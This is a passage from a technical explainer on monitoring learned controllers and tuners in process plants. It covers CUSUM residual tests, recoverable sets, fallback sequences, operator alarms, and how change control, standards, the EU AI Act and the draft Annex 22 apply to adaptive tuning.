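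A monitor's threshold can also be based on how badly the learned controller performs. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a power network. It collects held-out cases in which the learned policy was clearly costlier or riskier than a reference policy, then sets the threshold so that the fallback takes over in all but a chosen fraction of them. This method depends on the held-out cases including faults similar to those the system later encounters.

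An input monitor can miss a change in the equipment. Wu proves this for the glue machine described earlier. Two machines can have the same calibration and the same history of bead widths even though one machine's actuator absorbs a small pressure change and the other's passes it on. No monitor with only this information can distinguish the machines until the controller makes an adjustment.

### What the other two monitors miss

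A residual is the measured value minus the model's prediction. A residual monitor would detect Wu's faulty actuator after a few moves. It would not detect a longer dead time while the valve was not moving, because the delay has no effect until something changes.

The residual may not show what caused it. A fouled coil and a thermometer that reads low both make the measured water temperature lower than the model predicts for the valve opening. Opening the valve further is the right response to a fouled coil but is dangerous if the thermometer is reading low, so the plant needs a second thermometer to tell the two faults apart.

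More elaborate statistics don't necessarily help. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how likely each change was in the forward and reverse directions, and found no advantage over using the forward likelihood alone, which detected faults sooner.

Loop monitors are the most established of the three. Hägglund's *A Control-Loop Performance Monitor* describes one for PID controllers that needs only the controller's own settings and has been tested in industry. These monitors usually add up the error between sign changes. At a gain of 1.20, the heater's sticking valve produces more than 1 °C-minute of error in each half-cycle, whereas a 0.1 °C flicker lasting ten seconds produces less than 0.02. Counting sign changes alone works less well because noise adds extra ones, as the automation supplier ABB (2007)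 points out.

Too much gain, a sticking valve and an oscillating disturbance can all cause similar swings in a control loop. Thornhill and Hägglund found patterns in routine data that suggest which test to run next, but a full diagnosis typically requires taking the loop out of routine operation.

| Change on the heater | Input monitor | Residual monitor | Loop monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd combination of flow and valve opening | Detects it | Detects it only if the model is wrong there | Usually misses it |
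| Dead time doubles while the loop is quiet | Misses it | Misses it until the valve moves | Misses it until the loop swings |
| Valve starts to stick | Usually misses it | Detects it after some moves | Detects the cycling |
| Thermometer drifts | May detect it | Detects it, but not the cause | Usually misses it |

### A cumulative-sum test

A small, persistent residual matters more than one odd reading. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the residuals until they are too large to be chance. Let y be the latest residual divided by its normal standard deviation. The monitor keeps two sums, both starting at zero:

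C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + y − 0.5)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − y − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when either sum exceeds 5. The 0.5 allowance pulls both sums back towards zero in normal running. If the average residual shifts up by one standard deviation, C⁺ grows by about 0.5 a sample and reaches 5 after about ten samples. An allowance of half the shift gives the fastest average detection of that shift for a given false-alarm rate, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*.

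*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the test with a simple alarm on any single reading more than three standard deviations from average:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average samples to a CUSUM alarm | Average samples to a single-reading alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed residuals with a known average and standard deviation. Residuals from a real loop are often correlated, which usually makes false alarms more frequent.

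At one sample a minute, one false alarm in 465 samples is about three a day on every loop. A site with 300 loops would get about 930 a day, more than six times the 144 that the guideline of one alarm every ten minutes allows an operator. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the alerts.

By a standard approximation, raising the threshold to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, which would leave the site with about 45 a day. Detecting a one-standard-deviation shift then takes about 16 samples instead of 10. A threshold of 10 would cut false alarms to about six a day, but detection would take about 20 samples.

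### Is ten samples fast enough?

On the heater, ten samples at one a minute take ten minutes, or about 30 dead times, which is long enough for an unstable loop to swing several times. The gate's wait is 30 minutes, so the alarm would usually sound before the tuner could make another change.

The reactor has less time. Suppose its cooling valve is already fully open, its temperature is 175 °C, and something the model omits starts to warm it. The model predicts each minute's temperature from the last reading, with a normal error of 0.5 °C. With the threshold at 5, the average results are:

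| Unmodelled warming | Time to CUSUM alarm | Temperature at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C a minute | 2 minutes | 179 °C |
| 1 °C a minute | 4 minutes | 179 °C |
| 0.5 °C a minute | 10 minutes | 180 °C |
| 0.25 °C a minute | 38 minutes | 184.5 °C |
| 0.1 °C a minute | About 190 minutes | The trip at 191 °C acts first, after 160 minutes |

The test is good at catching fast warming, well before the ordinary temperature alarm at 185 °C. That alarm covers slow warming, which the test detects poorly because the allowance cancels most of each residual.

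However, the monitor can't replace the trip. Once the reactor reaches 191 °C, 4.5 minutes remain before it passes its safe limit. A trip has to finish within a guaranteed time, but the times in the table are averages, and many individual alarms would take longer.

### Does the filter's error margin still hold?

The runtime filter by Trakas and colleagues starts with a large margin for model error, then switches to a smaller one that has passed a test. The result of that test can go out of date.

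In one setting, the test shows that the chance of an error larger than the margin was below 25 per cent at some step. The filter may use the margin while that chance stays at or below 30 per cent, which leaves 5 percentage points for changes since the test. It calculates how much the chance could have risen from how far the process and the control action have moved and from a bound on changes in the disturbances.

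Suppose that, on the storage tank with the barrier condition, each point of difference in level can add 1 percentage point of risk, and nothing else has changed. A test at levels between 70 and 74 per cent then supports the smaller margin only between 69 and 75 per cent. At 80 per cent, the filter returns to the large margin. It also starts new tests at regular intervals, so results at that level can eventually justify a smaller margin there.

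An accepted margin expires only when the calculated rise in risk becomes too large, so new prediction errors alone don't cancel it. If a leak is bigger than even the large margin covers, the filter has nothing safer to return to, and a separate CUSUM on the residual would be a better warning.

In 200 simulated runs through a maze, the least cautious version used 52 per cent of the large margin on average and cut the robot's travel time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The estimated risk never exceeded 30 per cent. With two existing methods, which control only the average error rate over time, it exceeded that level in 99.5 and 65.5 per cent of runs.

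A 30 per cent risk per step is far too high for a pressure vessel. The paper also gives an upper bound on the chance of leaving the safe set, and in this setting the bound reaches 100 per cent five steps after the earliest possible acceptance. From then on, the guarantee no longer limits the true chance, though it may be much lower.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still return the process to safety. It is usually smaller than the safe set. The unstable reactor used earlier to explain the Lyapunov shield shows why. Its temperature deviation, x, grows by 10 per cent a minute, and each extra point of cooling removes 0.5 °C in that minute. If the fallback has 2 extra points available:

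next x = 1.1x − 1

The deviation shrinks only if x is below 10 °C. At 12 °C the reactor may still be well inside its operating envelope, but the fallback can't bring it back.

The switch must happen earlier still, because detection and switching take time. If they take four minutes and the learned controller adds no cooling during that time, x grows by 46 per cent. The process must therefore be within 6.8 °C of its setpoint when the trouble starts.

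| Limit on the deviation | Growth of 10% a minute | Growth of 30% a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable with 2 points of cooling | 10 °C | 3.3 °C |
| Recoverable after a four-minute delay | 6.8 °C | 1.2 °C |

If the real reactor heats up faster than modelled, a switch at 6.8 °C comes much too late. So a plant that has left the modelled region may have a smaller recoverable set than the one in its software.

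A learned supervisor can also shrink the set of states from which the fallback can recover. If it raises the feed so that steady running uses one of the two spare points of cooling, the fallback can recover from only 5 °C, even though the temperature hasn't changed. The fallback needs enough authority to undo whatever the learned system did, which may mean reserving some valve travel for it or letting it reduce the feed.

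In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) counts the monitor's averaging time as part of the delay and notes that tuning the monitor for fewer false alarms also leaves less time to switch. On the reactor, the six extra samples required by a higher CUSUM threshold could therefore make the switch too late.

*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) requires engineers to check beforehand that the fallback can handle every state in which a switch can occur. Its method switches when the time left is no more than one sampling interval, but assumes that the fallback then acts instantly. That assumption would not hold for the reactor, because its feed valve needs most of the trip's 1.5 minutes to close.

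Looking further ahead gives an earlier warning but can cause unnecessary interventions. In a driving simulation, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that looking one or two steps ahead gave warnings too late, and that four steps gave the best balance. On runs without faults, the false-rejection rate rose from 1 per cent at one step to 11 per cent at six, then fell to 2 per cent at eight. The fall may be due to chance, because the published averages are all close to multiples of a sixth, which suggests very few runs.

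### A response sequence

After an alarm, the plant could respond in this order:

1. Stop the tuner from learning and from writing new settings.
2. Keep the present gains if engineers have verified them for this condition. Otherwise, restore a set that they have verified.
3. Block setpoint changes from the supervisor, and allow only targets inside the verified range.
4. Hand the loop to an operator.
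5. Shut down in a controlled way if no verified controller can hold the process, or if the state is nearing the edge of the recoverable set.

A fast upset may require going straight to the last step. The interlock stays active throughout and waits for none of them.

Stopping the learning does so little harm that any of the three monitors can trigger it automatically. In *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms*, Hägglund and Åström proposed blocking adaptation during the first phase of a response to a disturbance, while a signal is saturated, and during oscillations caused by nonlinearities such as valve friction. Their principle is to adapt only when the control signal caused the change in the measurement.

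The tuner should also discard what it learned just before the alarm. A CUSUM roughly shows how much to discard, because the sum usually starts to climb near the change. In the worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the process shifts at the eighth reading and the alarm comes on the 12th, after the sum has been above zero for 11 readings. Discarding all 11 would lose some good data but remove everything recorded after the shift.

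The third step needs care because a setpoint change is itself a disturbance. Even lowering a reactor's temperature can let unreacted material build up, so it is usually safer to freeze the setpoint first.

### Hold the last gains, or restore old ones?

Holding the last gains avoids another change during an upset, but those gains may be causing the upset. Gains tuned for an old catalyst are too high for a fresh one, and freezing gains that have already drifted, as in the Rohrs example, does not correct them.

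The fallback gains can be wrong too. If the water flow falls to 25 per cent of normal, the idealised heater's process gain, dead time and time constant all quadruple. With the fallback gain of 1.20 and Ti still at 100 seconds, the gain margin is 0.98, so the loop is slightly unstable. The SIMC rule gives a Kc of about 0.63 and a Ti of 400 seconds for this flow, which restores a margin of 3.14.

One fallback may therefore not be enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes several fallback controllers that cover different regions, and allows switching between them as well as from the learned controller. Its check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period. On the heater, the choice of fallback would depend on the flowmeter reading, so a faulty flowmeter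 could cause the system to select the wrong gains.

The heater is stable without a controller, so an operator also has the simpler option of putting it in manual with the valve at 12.5 per cent, the right opening for a quarter of the normal flow. This stops any swing the controller was causing. On a reactor that runs away without control, the same action could be disastrous.

Whichever gains the plant uses, bumpless transfer keeps the change from moving the valve.

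### Preventing repeated switching

A fallback often steadies the loop, which clears the alarm. If the software then restarts the tuner automatically, the bad gains return and the cycle repeats.

A minimum wait between switches helps if it is longer than the time needed to observe a switch's effect. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) applies this rule to software agents that manage a mobile-phone network. The estimated delay around the loop is about 7 seconds, so each decision must stay in place for at least 8 seconds, and the test software will not start a run with a shorter wait. The heater would need a much longer wait, because its monitor alone takes about ten minutes to detect a moderate shift.

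*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a separate minimum wait for switching from a learned controller to a fallback, using the fallback's stability function. In a plant, a minimum wait should apply only to returning to a less cautious controller, and should never delay a switch to a safer one that engineers have verified for the plant's condition.

If there are several fallbacks, the system can also switch repeatedly between them when a measurement is near a boundary. The heater could switch to its low-flow gains below 45 per cent flow and leave them only above 55 per cent, so small fluctuations around 50 per cent would have no effect. A latch that an engineer must clear is a safer way to control the return to the tuner than any timer.

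### What the operator must see

An alarm that says only "AI fault" leaves the operator to work out what changed, what the software has already done and how much time remains. For the heater at low flow, a more useful message would be:

"Water flow is 25 per cent of normal. The temperature has differed from the prediction since about 14:02. The tuner has been off since 14:12. Kc has changed from 1.74 to 0.63, and Ti from 100 to 400 seconds. The steam valve is at 14 per cent, and the setpoint is locked at 60 °C. No interlocks are bypassed. If the swings have not halved by 14:30, the operator should put the loop in manual at 12.5 per cent."

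The screen should also show the measured and predicted temperatures on one graph, along with the recent gains, because a tuner can hide a failing valve. The X-15's adaptive gain partly hid component failures from its pilots in the same way.

The message gives the operator 18 minutes, which is reasonable for a heater but slightly less than the 20 to 30 minutes guidance recommends for safety alarms. In the worst case, the reactor's alarm leaves only 3 minutes before the trip, so its first three steps and any urgent shutdown must work without the operator.

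### Before the tuner starts again

A quiet loop under fallback gains doesn't show that the fault is gone. Someone has to find and repair the cause, and compare the suspect sensor with an independent one. The interlocks must also be back in service.

The engineers then need fresh evidence of how the plant responds. Wu's glue machine gets this from 16 test moves in both directions. The deadband estimate is reliable only if at least one move is large enough to get past the deadband. On the heater, a 1-point test could completely miss a valve that sticks over 2 points, while moves of 5 points up and down would reveal it. The engineers can use the results to recalculate the gain range, the fallback gains, the recoverable set and the normal size of the residuals. If the tuner has to relearn, it can do so in simulation on the updated model.

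A statistical test can help decide whether to deploy a retrained tuner. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for learned controllers, with three possible results: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain and use a conventional controller. The test searches for conditions near the boundary between success and failure, then estimates how often the controller would fail across a stated mix of normal and stressful conditions. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of these conditions.

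In tests on a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision for 88.6 per cent of controllers. Its formal guarantee is looser and allows up to a 10 per cent chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved.

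That guarantee covers only the stated mix of conditions. If the mix omits the fault that caused the alarm, passing shows little about whether the tuner can handle that fault next time. The guarantee also assumes that nobody selects the tuner for its test result. Suppose engineers keep retraining and retesting until a version passes. If each unsafe version has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one of seven unsafe versions will pass.

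Even after a pass, the tuner should first make recommendations without writing them, then resume writing within narrow limits. Starting both CUSUM sums at 2.5 instead of zero makes detection more sensitive during this period. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this reduces the average detection time for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35 samples if the fault is still present at restart. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 samples instead of 465.

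## Who may set the limits, and what do standards and law require?

A tuner needs somebody's permission to restart after a fault, and somebody has to approve every limit it runs under. In most plants the permission comes through management of change, a procedure for reviewing a modification before anyone makes it. The US rule that requires written safe limits also requires a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. DOE (2004), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, quotes the five matters the employer must consider first. For a plan to let a tuner adjust the water heater's gain, the answers might look like this:

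| What the employer must consider | Possible entry for the heater |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Step tests show a process gain up to 1.5, a dead time up to 30 seconds and a time constant near 100 seconds, which allow a gain margin of at least 2 |
| Impact on safety and health | The steam trip should face no more demands than before |
| Changes to operating procedures | How to switch off the tuner and restore a gain of 1.20 |
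| Time period | One year, or until the next coil cleaning if that comes sooner |
| Authorisation | A control engineer, a process-safety engineer and the shift manager |

Under the rule, the employer decides who signs. Of the three people in the last row, the control engineer can check the margin, the process-safety engineer knows the demand rate assumed for the trip, and the shift manager knows how often the heater runs at low flow. The tuner's supplier can provide evidence but has a commercial interest in wide limits, so it shouldn't approve them.

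### Is every new gain a "change"?

The procedure exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A technician can therefore swap a worn thermometer for an identical one without a review. Installing a tuner is different, since the non-mandatory guidelines in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2017) count revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and interlocks as equipment changes.

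It is less clear what to do when the tuner moves Kc from 1.32 to 1.45. If every such move needed a review, the heater could require 48 reviews a day, given its gate's 30-minute wait. A site with 300 similar loops could require 14,400 a day, which would be too many to read.

The practical answer is to approve a range and a tuning procedure once, then treat any gain set by that procedure within that range as normal operation. The definition of a replacement in kind gives this some support, though only by analogy, since a gain isn't a spare part. If the design specification allows Kc from 1.11 to 1.74, a gain of 1.45 satisfies it.

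The drug and medical-device industries have firmer precedents. Under the ICH Q8 guideline, a drug maker's adjustment to its settings counts as a change only if it goes outside the approved design space. Medical-device regulators use predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance how an adaptive device may change and within what limits. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that a UK commission recommended these plans, which the FDA already uses. The British government has since accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

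With advance approval, the heater's paperwork could work like this:

| Proposed action | New review? |
|---|---|
| Move Kc from 1.32 to 1.45 through the gate | No, but the gate logs it |
| Raise the upper limit from 1.74 to 2.0 | Yes |
| Cut the gate's waiting time from 30 to 5 minutes | Yes |
| Install a new version of the tuner, or give it a new reward | Yes |
| Let the tuner change the integral time as well | Yes |
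| Move the steam trip's setting | Yes, and the tuner may not request it |

### When an approval goes out of date

The weakness of advance approval is that it depends on the plant model. When low flow makes the heater unstable at a gain of 1.74, the tuner is still inside its approved range. Nobody has to file a change request, because the equipment is the same and the operating procedures may allow low flow.

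The approval should therefore state the conditions it depends on, such as a flow above two-thirds of normal, and the software should suspend the tuner when a monitor shows they no longer hold. Interacting loops, like those on the grinding mill, need joint approval.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool outside the conditions it was trained on. The tool rated the risk of manufacturing deviations, which are departures from the approved process. It was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There it searched for words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and rated every deviation low or medium, although some should have been rated high.

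The quality team had approved every rating, and each looked plausible. Bhandari and the company found the error only when they compared several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't trained on.

An engineer who approved the heater's gain changes one at a time could make a similar mistake. Each 10 per cent step looks harmless, but a month of steps in the same direction may mean that the valve is sticking. Reviewing the gate's log periodically would probably reveal more faults than approving each step.

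### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's Signals Directorate and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, does not override existing law.

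The introduction cites process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes as examples of serious risk. The agencies describe drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data, and say that changes to the production process can cause it. They advise owners to monitor for drift, validate models regularly, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system. On the heater, that would mean returning to the fallback gain when the residual monitor raises an alarm. The agencies give no figures for the thresholds, which depend on the process.

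They warn that somebody could bypass functional safety measures by manipulating an AI system's data, model or software. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

They also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. When AI updates control logic, the owner should add points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state. This suits a tuner better than asking an operator to approve each gain, because an operator can more easily judge whether the tuner should keep running after the flow drops than whether a particular gain is right.

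The agencies want the plant to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Staff should add the new ways the AI can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, which is also a concern at Yokkaichi.

Some of the advice fits tuners poorly. CISA and its partners prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI persistent access back into it. Their worked examples involve predictive maintenance, which requires only read access. A tuner has to write gains, so the plant must either run it inside the control network or have a person transfer the approved gains into it. The agencies also expect software safety thresholds to shift from fixed values towards anomaly detection as operators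 gain experience. That may improve alarms, but replacing the gate's fixed range with an anomaly detector would remove a limit that holds even when the detector is wrong.

### A tuner beside the safety function, or AI inside it

The agencies complain that international AI standards are mostly written for office computing. The closest document for plants is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It describes three arrangements:

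| Arrangement | Example on the fictional reactor |
|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A neural network estimates the temperature and decides when to trip |
| A conventional safety function protecting AI-controlled equipment | A fixed trip at 191 °C protects a reactor whose gains a learned tuner sets |
| AI used to develop a safety function | A language model drafts the trip logic, and engineers check it |

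Nearly every tuner in use or under test belongs in the middle row. Keeping the safety system separate, as IEC 61511 encourages, lets the plant change the tuner without certifying the trip again. However, a tuner can become part of a safety function without any change to its software. If a hazard study relies on the tuner to raise the reactor's gain in time to prevent a runaway, the tuner performs a safety function, and the plant needs evidence that it works reliably enough.

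That evidence is hard to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in 100 demands, the minimum for SIL 2, engineers would need 299 independent, realistic tests without a failure. Showing fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands would take 2,995 tests. For an ordinary valve, they can use failure records from many identical valves. A retrained neural network has no such record, so engineers have to start the tests again.

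TR 5469 is still the current edition, and as a technical report it contains descriptions and methods but no requirements. ISO/IEC is developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to replace it, covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same scope for the new series. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. The requirements part entered the work programme in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC, and does not appear to have been published, so a plant can't yet certify a learned safety function against it.

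### When EU law treats a tuner as a safety component

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include any AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

A tuner can meet the first condition even if its supplier describes it as an energy saver. Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Although its purpose is efficiency, the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Failure can include drift, instability and late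 outputs, but the danger must be more than theoretical.

For the water heater, a supplier could argue that an independent steam trip keeps a bad gain from hurting anyone. That argument is weaker for the reactor, where bad gains can push the temperature past its safe limit even when the trip works. A clearer case is the draft's example for pressure equipment, an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. The category can also include software that a supplier sells as an add-on, update or remote service.

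The second condition depends on the equipment, since many pressure vessels need an outside assessment but simpler ones do not. Under European Commission guidance, the AI is still high-risk even if the manufacturer may legally use an internal check because it follows harmonised standards. A tuner that a plant's own engineers write for an old reactor is harder to classify, because it may not be part of any product on the market.

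The other route covers critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this route a narrow gateway because the AI must be intended for use as a safety component. A tuner meant only to save energy at a waterworks would probably fall outside it.

These interpretations could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Arnold & Porter reports that the trade body MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty over medical devices that combine rules with AI. A learned tuner behind a fixed gate also combines the two.

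The duties have also been postponed. For critical infrastructure, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Arthur Cox. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as industrial machinery.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The manufacturer must also set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A learned tuner for a compressor's ordinary speed controller would not automatically be a safety component, but one that could change the compressor's overspeed trip would probably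 break these rules.

### A proposed ban in medicines

European medicines regulators have proposed the strictest rule on continued learning. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, drafted with the European Commission, covers AI in critical manufacturing applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows models whose parameters stay fixed after training and which always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning in use, and language models, "should not be used" in these applications.

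The rule would affect tuners differently depending on how they learn:

| Tuner | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Relay auto-tuner with a fixed formula | Outside it, because it does not learn from data |
| Neural network that selects gains but no longer trains | Allowed if it passes the required tests |
| Bayesian optimiser searching during production | Excluded while it searches, because each trial updates its model |
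| Reinforcement-learning agent that keeps training on the plant | Excluded |

So the controller's gains could still keep changing, provided the rule that selects them stays the same. A company could also switch off the optimiser after a search and use the gains it found. The tests in the draft are mainly for models that classify or predict. Accuracy on labelled examples would be of little use for judging a tuner's stability margin.

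The draft also requires the company to evaluate whether to test the model again after any change to the model, the system or the process, and to justify a decision not to. The company must monitor whether incoming data still resemble the conditions in the approved use.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. It had drawn about 1,300 comments, and minutes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) give early 2027 as the expected publication date. The final version may not keep the ban on continued learning. At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*).

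### Should a tuner keep learning?

The best argument for banning further training in service is that test results apply only to the version tested. Further training can make a tuner much worse, as it did with the small language model described earlier, so a plant that allowed it might no longer be running the tuner its engineers approved. A frozen model can also fail when the plant changes, but engineers can at least reproduce the failure and work out what went wrong.

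Supporters of bounded adaptation reply that a ban stops the tuner from adapting while the plant keeps changing. Catalyst ages and coils foul, and a model that can't learn from this becomes less suitable every month. Many commenters on Annex 22 oppose banning particular technologies. GMP Publishing reports that they would rather base the rules on how critical the application is and what the company intends to use the AI for. Removing the ban might change less than they hope, since Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models would still struggle with the draft's other demands, such as proving that nobody used the test data in training.

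The disagreement is easier to resolve for gains than for trips. On the heater, engineers can check every gain between 1.11 and 1.74 without knowing which one the tuner will select. As long as the plant stays in its modelled region, further learning can only move Kc among values they have already accepted. A trip decision is either yes or no, so a gate cannot clip a wrong "no" to a safer value. This is a good reason to ban continued learning inside a safety function while allowing it in a tuner behind fixed limits.

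The reactor that can run away is a harder case, because fouling can move both its lower and upper gain limits. A company could let a copy of the tuner learn without write access while a frozen version runs the loop. The copy would replace the frozen version only after passing a fresh set of tests and a management-of-change review. Monthly updates would let the tuner keep up with a slowly ageing catalyst, but not with the sudden change when a crew replaces the catalyst.
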